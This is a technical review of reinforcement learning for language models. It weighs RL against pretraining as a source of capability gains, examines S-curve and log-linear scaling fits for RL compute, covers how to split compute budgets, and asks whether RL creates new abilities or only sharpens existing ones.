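| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
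| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because OpenAI measures its losses on private code that Anthropic does not have. The index scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, although their base models predict code almost equally well. That is about the same as the gap between o3 and Claude Fable 5, which came out 14 months after o3 and scores 169.9, about 21 points higher.

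GPT-4.5 has a better base model than GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not train it to reason at length the way it trained o1 and o3. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 improvement in loss from GPT-4o's base model to o3's would be worth about 0.7 points, so something other than pretraining loss would account for more than 21 of the 22 points. The rate is uncertain because it comes from one pair of models, and it is not constant. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by about half as many points for each unit that loss fell. But even if lower loss were worth five times as much as the GPT-4.5 comparison suggests, it would explain less than 4 of the 22 points.

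The three Claude models show the same pattern. Anthropic released them between June 2024 and February 2025, and the index rose by 10.5 points while the loss stayed at 0.279.

Similar pairs exist among newer models. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and scores 179.4. Opus 5.5 has a noticeably worse loss than the August model, at 0.243, but scores higher, at 177.4. These gaps are small, and the August model may have been unfinished. Still, they suggest that what happens after pretraining still affects how the strongest models rank.

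### How much of the gain comes from RL compute?

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits RL with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. That is probably right, but several other things changed along with the amount of RL, so the comparison shows only that the gain did not come from a lower pretraining loss.

Two base models can have the same loss and still differ. OpenAI's test data consist of code, so a base model that had learned more mathematics or biology might show little or no improvement on them. The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 make it likely but not certain that their base models were closely related.

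The data used after pretraining changed too. Between one model and the next, a developer may write better tasks, fix faulty graders, add worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning or improve the RL algorithm. Any of these can raise the score at the same RL compute. Cursor used the same base model for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which makes them easier to compare, but it also made the tasks harder, used many more of them and added a training method that gives the model written hints where it makes a mistake, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

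Longer thinking is the most awkward confounder. GPT-4o answers almost immediately, while o1 and o3 write a long chain of thought first, so they also use far more compute on each question. The Claude models allow a rough comparison. Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet had no extended thinking mode, and 3.6 scored 2.9 points higher than 3.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced one and scored 7.6 points higher than 3.6. Thinking time may not explain all of the larger gain, because Anthropic may well have used more RL for 3.7 too.

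Even with full access to the models, researchers could only partly separate the effects of RL from those of longer thinking. They could restrict o3 to short answers and measure how much of the gain disappears, but the lost gain would still be partly due to RL, because RL taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought. Simply letting GPT-4o write more would not turn it into o3. R1-Zero started from a known base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning, so neither a better base model nor copied solutions can explain its large gain in mathematics. But its answers also grew longer during training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer thinking.

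RL with verifiable rewards works best on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such problems because they are easy to grade. An index built from benchmarks may therefore overstate RL's value for work that is hard to grade. The table is good evidence of RL's effect on mathematics, coding and science questions, but weaker evidence of its effect on work such as writing a legal argument.

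The table also lacks RL compute, which would be the most useful number. The closest substitute is OpenAI's statement about o3. If training compute rose tenfold between o1 and o3, that increase accompanied a gain of 6.5 index points, after a gain of 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1. All the confounders above apply to the 6.5-point gain, including longer thinking, which OpenAI said it had also scaled up by an order of magnitude. The gain is therefore better attributed to everything OpenAI did in those months than to the tenfold increase in RL alone.

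### The wider trend

If RL had such a large effect, progress should also have sped up across the industry. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the previous two. Progress also sped up by 40% on the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and AI companies' growing focus on RL.

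The timing fits the RL explanation only loosely. Epoch AI dates the change in its index to April 2024, but OpenAI released the first version of o1 that September. The METR measure changed in October 2024, which fits better. Break points in noisy trends are imprecise, so a five-month gap does not refute the RL explanation. But companies were also changing their data and spending in 2024, and the timing alone doesn't show which of these causes was responsible. The models with equal loss are much better evidence.

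That evidence is strongest for 2024 and early 2025, when base models were improving slowly. Since then, pretraining has sped up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Capability scores did not accelerate as much, according to 机器之心's account of their analysis. Anthropic's loss dropped from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, while the index rose by 39 points. Because both stages were improving at once, these charts can't show how much of the recent progress came from RL. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP, which would at least show how much of the pretraining improvement came from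 extra compute.

Dividing the credit between pretraining and RL may not make much sense if each multiplies the other's effects. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor found lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. Cursor's plans are consistent with this. After using more compute for RL on one base model than was used to pretrain it, the company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

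## How predictable are the returns to more RL compute?

Developers use scaling laws fitted to small models to forecast a large model's pretraining loss before training it. RL on language models had nothing comparable until October 2025, when Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, published a training recipe called ScaleRL and a formula for how a model's pass rate grows with RL compute. They derived both from experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 100,000 for a single run.

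### An S-shaped curve

The formula is

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours.
- R is the pass rate at that point: the average share of correct answers on problems kept out of training.
- R0 is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R0.
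- B sets the steepness. At four times Cmid, the model has made 80% of its gain if B is 1 and 94% if B is 2.

With the invented values R0 = 0.20, A = 0.61, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate after 4,000 GPU-hours is 0.20 + 0.41 / 2 = 0.405. After 16,000, Cmid / C is a quarter, so the pass rate is 0.20 + 0.41 / 1.25 = 0.528. It reaches 0.586 at 64,000 and 0.604 at 256,000. The first quadrupling of compute adds about 12 percentage points, the second 6 and the third 2, although the third requires sixteen times as many additional GPU-hours as the first. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped and steepest at Cmid.

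Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law instead, in which the gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1/C^B. The two formulas are almost identical far above Cmid, but they can give very different forecasts at lower compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest run, using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and got a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem every time. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the estimate fell to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

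### What the longest run tested

That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a much smaller model. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. The team fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the results from the second half fell close to its forecast. The same test worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. For that model, the team fitted the curve using data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 45,000.

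These tests were easier than they sound. By the fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter run (Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. The forecast therefore had to predict a rise of only one or two percentage points in the model's score. When the team ran the same recipe three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 (1.5 percentage points) either way. The Scout forecast covered 90% to 98% of the gain, and the team's shorter tests, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, covered about 90% to 97%.

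The runs are good evidence that a well-designed RL run stays stable for a long time and flattens where the fitted curve predicts. They are much weaker evidence that a developer could forecast the result early on. Fitting the curve to only the first 10,000 GPU-hours of the long run, before the midpoint, would have been a far harder test.

A forecast also assumes that training stays stable. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit before they were complete. In the standard set-up, training usually deteriorated once 10–15% of answers were cut off, and it did not recover without intervention. A curve fitted to the stable part of such a run would give no warning of this, but the share of unfinished answers would, and Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring it.

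### What raises the ceiling?

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. To find out which parts of the recipe matter, the team started from a baseline close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time.

Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, a more precise format, raised the fitted ceiling by a surprisingly large amount, from 0.52 to 0.61. RL systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update scales each token's contribution by the ratio of these probabilities, so small numerical errors directly affect what the model learns.

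The loss function, which turns advantages into weight changes, also affected the ceiling. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Like GRPO, DAPO clips updates, so once a token reaches the limit, it has no further effect on training for the rest of the batch. CISPO, an alternative, caps how much the token counts but keeps training on it, and its ceiling was much higher. With DAPO, changing the limit also changed the ceiling.

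Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss over tokens and whether to send new weights to the generating chips while they are in the middle of generating a response.

Once the team had settled on ScaleRL, they varied the scale of training:

| Set-up | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
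| Batch of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Increasing model size helped most. The larger model, Scout, surpassed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute, although this comparison excludes the extra compute needed to pretrain a larger model.

The larger batch and the longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run only 15%. A developer who compared the two at that point would probably choose the wrong one. Most of the team's comparisons of recipe choices lasted just 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some versions became unstable beyond that. The ceilings fitted to these short runs therefore deserve some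 caution.

A second round of experiments gives another reason for caution. The team took the complete ScaleRL recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other. Returning to lower precision or to DAPO's loss made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, even though lower precision had lowered the baseline's ceiling by nine points. Khatri and colleagues still recommend higher precision, which helped with Scout, and CISPO, which needs less careful tuning than DAPO's loss. But several of these choices seem to protect against the same instabilities, so a fix that looks vital in a less stable recipe may add little once the others are in place.

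### A straight line instead

Other researchers describe the returns to RL with a simpler formula:

R = R0 + b × log(C / Cref)

Here b is the slope and Cref is the compute at which the line starts from R0. On a logarithmic axis this is a straight line with no ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported similar gains in April 2026 for its model Muse Spark, whose training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. Training scores are weaker evidence than scores on held-out problems, because a model can improve more on the tasks it practises than on others.

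Cheng and colleagues tested both formulas on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and another added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 training steps and then continued both runs to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as at step 200. Unlike Khatri's team, they measured performance on public benchmarks in mathematics, coding and planning.

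Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with coding problems flattened, so the S-curve did better on most benchmarks and the straight line overestimated scores by a growing margin. Forecasts of mathematics scores and of the average score remained fairly accurate up to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. The average also changes more smoothly than the individual scores, so a good forecast of the average does not guarantee a good one for any particular skill.

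In the run with coding problems, the fitted line for scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose about 22 points per tenfold increase in compute. The model scored 46% at step 200, so the line would pass the maximum score of 100% before compute had grown a further 300-fold.

### Why a short run cannot reveal the ceiling

The invented example from earlier shows how such different formulas can fit the same data. The first column of pass rates below comes from the example's original curve, which has a ceiling of 0.61. The second comes from a straight line that rises by 0.123 with every quadrupling of compute. The third comes from another S-curve with the same R0 but a ceiling of 0.90, B = 0.82 and Cmid = 11,700.

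| GPU-hours | S-curve, ceiling 0.61 | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 2,000 | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| 4,000 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 16,000 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.595 |
| 64,000 | 0.586 | 0.651 | 0.761 |
| 256,000 | 0.604 | 0.774 | 0.848 |

The straight line stays within 0.01 of the first curve from 1,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a run that covers only the middle cannot show whether the trend will later flatten.

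The two S-curves, one with a ceiling of 0.61 and the other with a ceiling of 0.90, differ by less than 0.004 from 500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Even with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, a single measurement of the pass rate has a random error of up to about 0.004. A researcher who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would have great difficulty telling which ceiling was right, because the bend that reveals the ceiling comes later.

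The fits to Qwen3-14B have this problem. For the mathematics-only run, the best S-curve on the benchmark MATH500 had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed. The ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was also 100%, and the curve's midpoint was at over a million GPU-hours. For the run that included coding problems, the same scores gave an estimated LiveCodeBench ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run limits.

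They also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas work over short ranges. In their simplified model of RL, training shifts probability between strategies for solving a problem, as the next section explains in more detail. Both formulas approximate the resulting curve, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the range they cover. The error stays below 1% as long as the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. Both formulas should therefore fit well over such a range, and a good fit there is not evidence that either holds over a longer one.

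### Other tasks and larger budgets

The S-curve of Khatri and colleagues describes the pass rate on held-out problems drawn at random from the same collection as the training problems. This is sensible for studying scaling because it keeps other sources of variation out of the measurement. But users care about tasks that differ from the training problems, and performance on those tracks the held-out pass rate less closely. Scores on AIME 2024, an outside benchmark, also rose steadily in the team's longest runs. In runs with small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising. A developer watching only the held-out problems would not have seen that extra compute had stopped improving those scores.

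Scores on more distant tasks may even fall, and a formula fitted to mathematics scores can't predict such changes. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B improved from 75.5% to 87.4% on MATH500 but dropped from 30.9% to 22.7% on a tool-use test and from 66.2% to 59.6% on an instruction-following test. In one tool-use task that Cheng and colleagues describe, the trained model made the correct call but then made up further interaction and repeated the call, which counted as a failure. A version also trained on coding problems did better than the mathematics-only version on planning but worse on tool use.

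Another limit is that all these forecasts extend to only two to three times the compute used to fit them, whereas Zheng and colleagues tested their forecasts for games at up to a hundred times. The largest run here is also small by the standards of leading companies. If one of their models gets around 100 million GPU-hours of RL, as in the previous section's illustrative split, that is a thousand times as many as the largest ScaleRL run used. Such a company can run larger experiments itself, and may have much better forecasts than the public does. The published forecasts come from models that answer a single mathematics or coding question at a time. Khatri's team left tasks with many steps, such as those of a software agent, to future work.

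### How much compute should go to pretraining?

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it between a better base model and RL. Trying many combinations with large language models would be extremely expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

The researchers pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, with each move written as four tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The main RL experiments covered four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining.

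Most of these runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so the team used the straight-line formula. They found that pretraining affects both the height and the slope of the line:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 Cref)

Here, Cref is a fixed reference level of RL compute, and f(L) is the pass rate at that level, which rises as the pretraining loss, L, falls. The slope, g, is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, T, and more weakly with the number of parameters, N. So a better-pretrained model has a higher pass rate at any given level of RL compute, and it usually improves faster as well.

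Models with lower pretraining loss strongly tended to have higher pass rates after RL, and the rank correlation strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as RL compute grew. This agrees with Cursor's findings on its coding models.

Shen and colleagues also tested the formula on runs left out of the fit. When they held back one run at a time, the typical error was about 0.02 in the pass rate, and half that if they supplied the measured pretraining loss instead of estimating it. To test extrapolation to larger models, which is harder and is what developers care about, they held back all the runs of the largest model, and the error rose to 0.048.

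For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the total compute budget to go to RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Early in pretraining, the model benefits little from RL because it rarely finds a full solution and so rarely earns a reward. As pretraining continues, each additional token helps less, and RL becomes the better use of compute.

Part of this steep rise comes from keeping the model small. A larger compute budget would normally go toward a larger model, which can keep learning from pretraining for longer. When the team used their formula to choose the model size as well, the best RL share rose more slowly, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These are shares of FLOP, and RL's share of GPU time would typically be higher.

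The best split also depends on the measure of success. All these shares maximise pass@1. For pass@16, RL did little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

The ceiling seems to depend on pretraining too. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate it. Their ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and base models with lower loss had higher ceilings. Estimating the ceiling for the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much RL compute per run.

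Chess differs from language in ways that could change these numbers. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, need no knowledge of the world, and are graded perfectly. Shen and colleagues therefore do not present their percentages as predictions for language models. They tested the general pattern in text by pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and applying RL to 14 checkpoints saved after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again did better after RL and improved faster. They did not search for the best split in this test. The chess results are a reason to expect the best RL share to grow with the budget, but they don't show what that share should be for a large language model.

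### How should a developer divide the RL budget?

Within RL, a developer can use extra compute for more problems per batch, more rollouts per problem or more updates. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, a separate team, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), ran about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments to find the best balance. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tried up to 2,048 rollouts per problem.

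At small budgets, a few rollouts per problem worked best, because they left compute for more updates. As the budget grew, the best number rose and then levelled off, at about 512 for easy problems, which the model initially solved 30–60% of the time.

On hard problems, which the model solved at most 6% of the time, the best group size (the number of attempts per problem) levelled off at a lower value. This is surprising, because rare successes are easier to find in a large group. The *IsoCompute Playbook*'s explanation is that large groups also use a lot of compute on problems the model still fails every time, while smaller groups allow more updates from problems it can already sometimes solve. Large groups did help when the goal was to solve as many different hard problems as possible at least once in four attempts.

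For the same compute, training with groups of 128 also gave more even progress across problems than training with groups of 8. This matters because when a model trains on many problems at once, an update that helps with one can undo progress on another. Even in the easy set, the trained model almost never solved some problems that it had solved at least 30% of the time before training.

The best number of rollouts per problem also depended on how many problems there were to train on. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With only 500, it levelled off at 256, and more rollouts led to overfitting, where the model's results on new problems got worse as it kept training on the same ones.

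Khatri and colleagues found, by contrast, that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered. But they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems per batch. The two results are compatible, because modest changes within a fixed batch make little difference even though a much larger budget makes it worthwhile to use many more rollouts per problem.

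A very weak model may need a different approach. According to *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026), a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts might need 10,000 rollouts to get a stable learning signal from it. The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and problems in combinatorics and probability. On one set of test problems, the ScaleRL recipe raised the model's accuracy from 2.5% to 5.8%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 5.6%. The paper's own method reached 14.2%. It first showed the model several worked solutions to each problem, until the model could solve the problem at least 5% of the time, and only then used RL, adding rollouts where training failed. This method changes both the fine-tuning data and the RL, so the gain does not measure the value of extra rollouts alone. Still, the results show that the best recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model may offer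 little advantage on a much weaker one.

The developer must also choose which model to train. At the same budget, a larger model gets fewer rollouts and updates. Wilhelm and Kao (2026, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at equal FLOP. To save compute, they trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. They found no single best way to divide compute among model size, rollouts, updates and grading.

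The best share of compute to spend on updates also depended on the grader. When simple rules graded the solutions, the 3-billion-parameter model earned the most reward with about 72% of the compute going to updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model graded each step instead, the best share was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the compute.

These results are tentative because Wilhelm and Kao repeated few of their runs and generated only two rollouts per problem. The split that earned the most reward in training did not always give the most correct answers on the test. The best test scores for five types of grader ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, and with that many questions, chance alone can move a score by about two points.

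## Does RL teach new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

When RL raises a model's pass@1, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more consistent on problems it already solved some of the time. The difference affects where a developer should put its compute. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining determines which problems the model can solve, and RL can't improve the model further once it always solves the ones its base model could solve occasionally. If RL can also add abilities, longer training and better exploration could keep increasing the range of problems the model can solve.

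### One attempt against many

Researchers usually look for new abilities by comparing the base model and the RL-trained model on pass@k with a large k. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, the model might solve A 95% of the time and never solve B.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 | Average pass@256 |
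|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 50.8% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 47.5% | 50.0% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model looks almost twice as good. With four or more attempts, the base model does better because it will eventually solve problem B.

Saying that a model "never" solves a problem is a simplification. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so a test can show only that a success is too rare to appear in the attempts made. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The dispute is therefore about which solutions RL makes likely enough to find in practice and which it makes too rare to find.

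A fall in pass@256 doesn't hurt a user who wants one good answer. It matters more when a program can check hundreds of attempts, as with software tests. It also matters for further RL, because the model learns almost nothing from problems it now almost never solves.

### The case that RL only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems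 solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

A model that guesses often enough may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the team read the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. Programming showed the same pattern as mathematics, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

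Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the RL-trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers, and found them about as likely, per token, as the answers the base model is most likely to write itself. This evidence is thinner, because it comes from two AIME problems with 16 answers from each model, and because a per-token average can hide a large difference over a whole answer. If the base model gave each token of a 1,000-token solution just 1% less probability than the RL-trained model did, it would be about 23,000 times less likely to write that solution.

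Even if Yue and colleagues' conclusion is right, RL could still improve models a lot. They tried six RL algorithms, and each left the model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Closing that gap would be a large improvement, even without any new abilities. They also found that raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

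### Longer training and more rollouts

A team at NVIDIA took the opposite view in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged RL. The team argued that base models outperform RL-trained models over many attempts mainly in subjects the base models already know well, and that long RL can substantially expand what a model can do in other subjects. The team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and used a version of GRPO with several measures to keep the model exploring. For example, a penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, which the team periodically replaced with a newer one. The second version of the model trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles.

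Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later compared both versions with the starting model, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. The first version gained 36 and lost 163. In line with ProRL's argument, 39 of the second version's 48 gains were outside mathematics, but so were 113 of its 175 losses.

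Results differed widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the starting model and the ProRL model both reached 100%. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the ProRL model only 30%. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

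The mathematics results at thousands of attempts probably overstate the starting model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would almost certainly find the right one within 8,192 attempts. RL makes a model's final answers less varied, so the trained model has fewer chances to guess correctly by luck. Luck could explain some of the starting model's three-question lead on AIME 2024 (93.3% against 83.3% for the first version), but it cannot explain the losses Yue and colleagues found in programming.

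Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL's performance also levelled off after about 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, and that further training made the model worse at mathematics. When they continued from the same point with 512 rollouts per problem, the model improved again.

Their explanation is that probabilities must add up to one, so when an update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, correct answers missing from the sample can lose probability. In their simplified model of a single update, the average size of this effect for a token of probability p is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of rollouts, so it shrinks quickly as N grows. Problem B in the example above shows why this might matter. With 16 rollouts, the base model has a 72% chance of never solving B, in which case nothing in the update would keep that solution from losing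 probability. With 512 rollouts, the chance is about 0.003%. The experiment shows that too few rollouts can cause a plateau, but the improvement in average scores does not by itself show that the model recovered the questions it had lost.

Another possible remedy is to learn only from answers that score below the group's average. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that this variant of GRPO improved performance while keeping most of the base model's variety. Training this way avoids reinforcing the mistaken steps in answers that still reach a correct result.

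The model's training before RL may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares RL applied directly to a pretrained model with RL applied after supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems. Without the fine-tuning, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The proposed reason is that training a model on the solutions first leaves little for it to discover through RL. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments and still found that base models did better. However, they allowed more attempts, and an RL-trained model's lead at 32 attempts can disappear by 256.

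### A change in the choice of method

Cheng and colleagues got both results from one model. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@1 after (%) | Pass@1024 before (%) | Pass@1024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
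| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

For Gemma-3-12B, a Google model trained on the same problems, pass@1024 fell on all three mathematics benchmarks and rose from 16% to 30% on BoxNet. Across both models, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons and rose on BoxNet, a puzzle that both base models rarely solved.

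The AIME figures could easily change, because each competition has only 30 questions. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two questions. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Qwen's rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once.

After RL on mathematics and code, success rates on some CodeContests problems changed by far too much to be chance. One problem requires adding up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After RL, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded and the trained model succeeded 74 times. RL can therefore remove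 a working ability, and it can also raise a success rate from below 0.3% to about 7%.

The team compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after RL on mathematics, using 16 answers per problem from each model. Another language model sorted the answers into routes. Two answers follow the same route if they share the main idea, even if one contains an arithmetic error. The average number of routes per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model used three routes, but after RL all 16 answers used binary search.

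But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. That figure is an upper estimate of how often RL produced something new, because a route that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. A second batch from the base model would therefore also contain some "new" routes. The evidence is stronger when a route is absent from the base model's answers but common after RL. On a problem about finding patterns in text, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster search.

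*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) counts distinct correct and incorrect solution paths separately, and the results vary by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, RL reduced the number of incorrect paths and increased the number of correct ones.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a model of RL in which the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training raises the probability of strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar problems. In the limit of long training, the chance of picking a valid strategy on a new problem is

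(base probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) / (base probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose the base model tries algebra 60% of the time, exhaustive search 38% and a geometric trick 2%, and only the trick works. If training eliminates algebra, the success rate rises to 2 / (38 + 2) = 5%, and pass@16 rises from 28% to 56%. If training eliminates the trick instead, the success rate falls to zero. Reweighting existing strategies is therefore enough to make coverage grow or shrink. But because the theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, it can't rule out that RL sometimes creates new ones as well.

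Chess allows a closer look, because a position has a limited number of legal moves and researchers can calculate the probability of each one. Shen and colleagues checked whether RL merely sharpens the fine-tuned policy, which would mean

π_RL(move) ∝ π_SFT(move)^α

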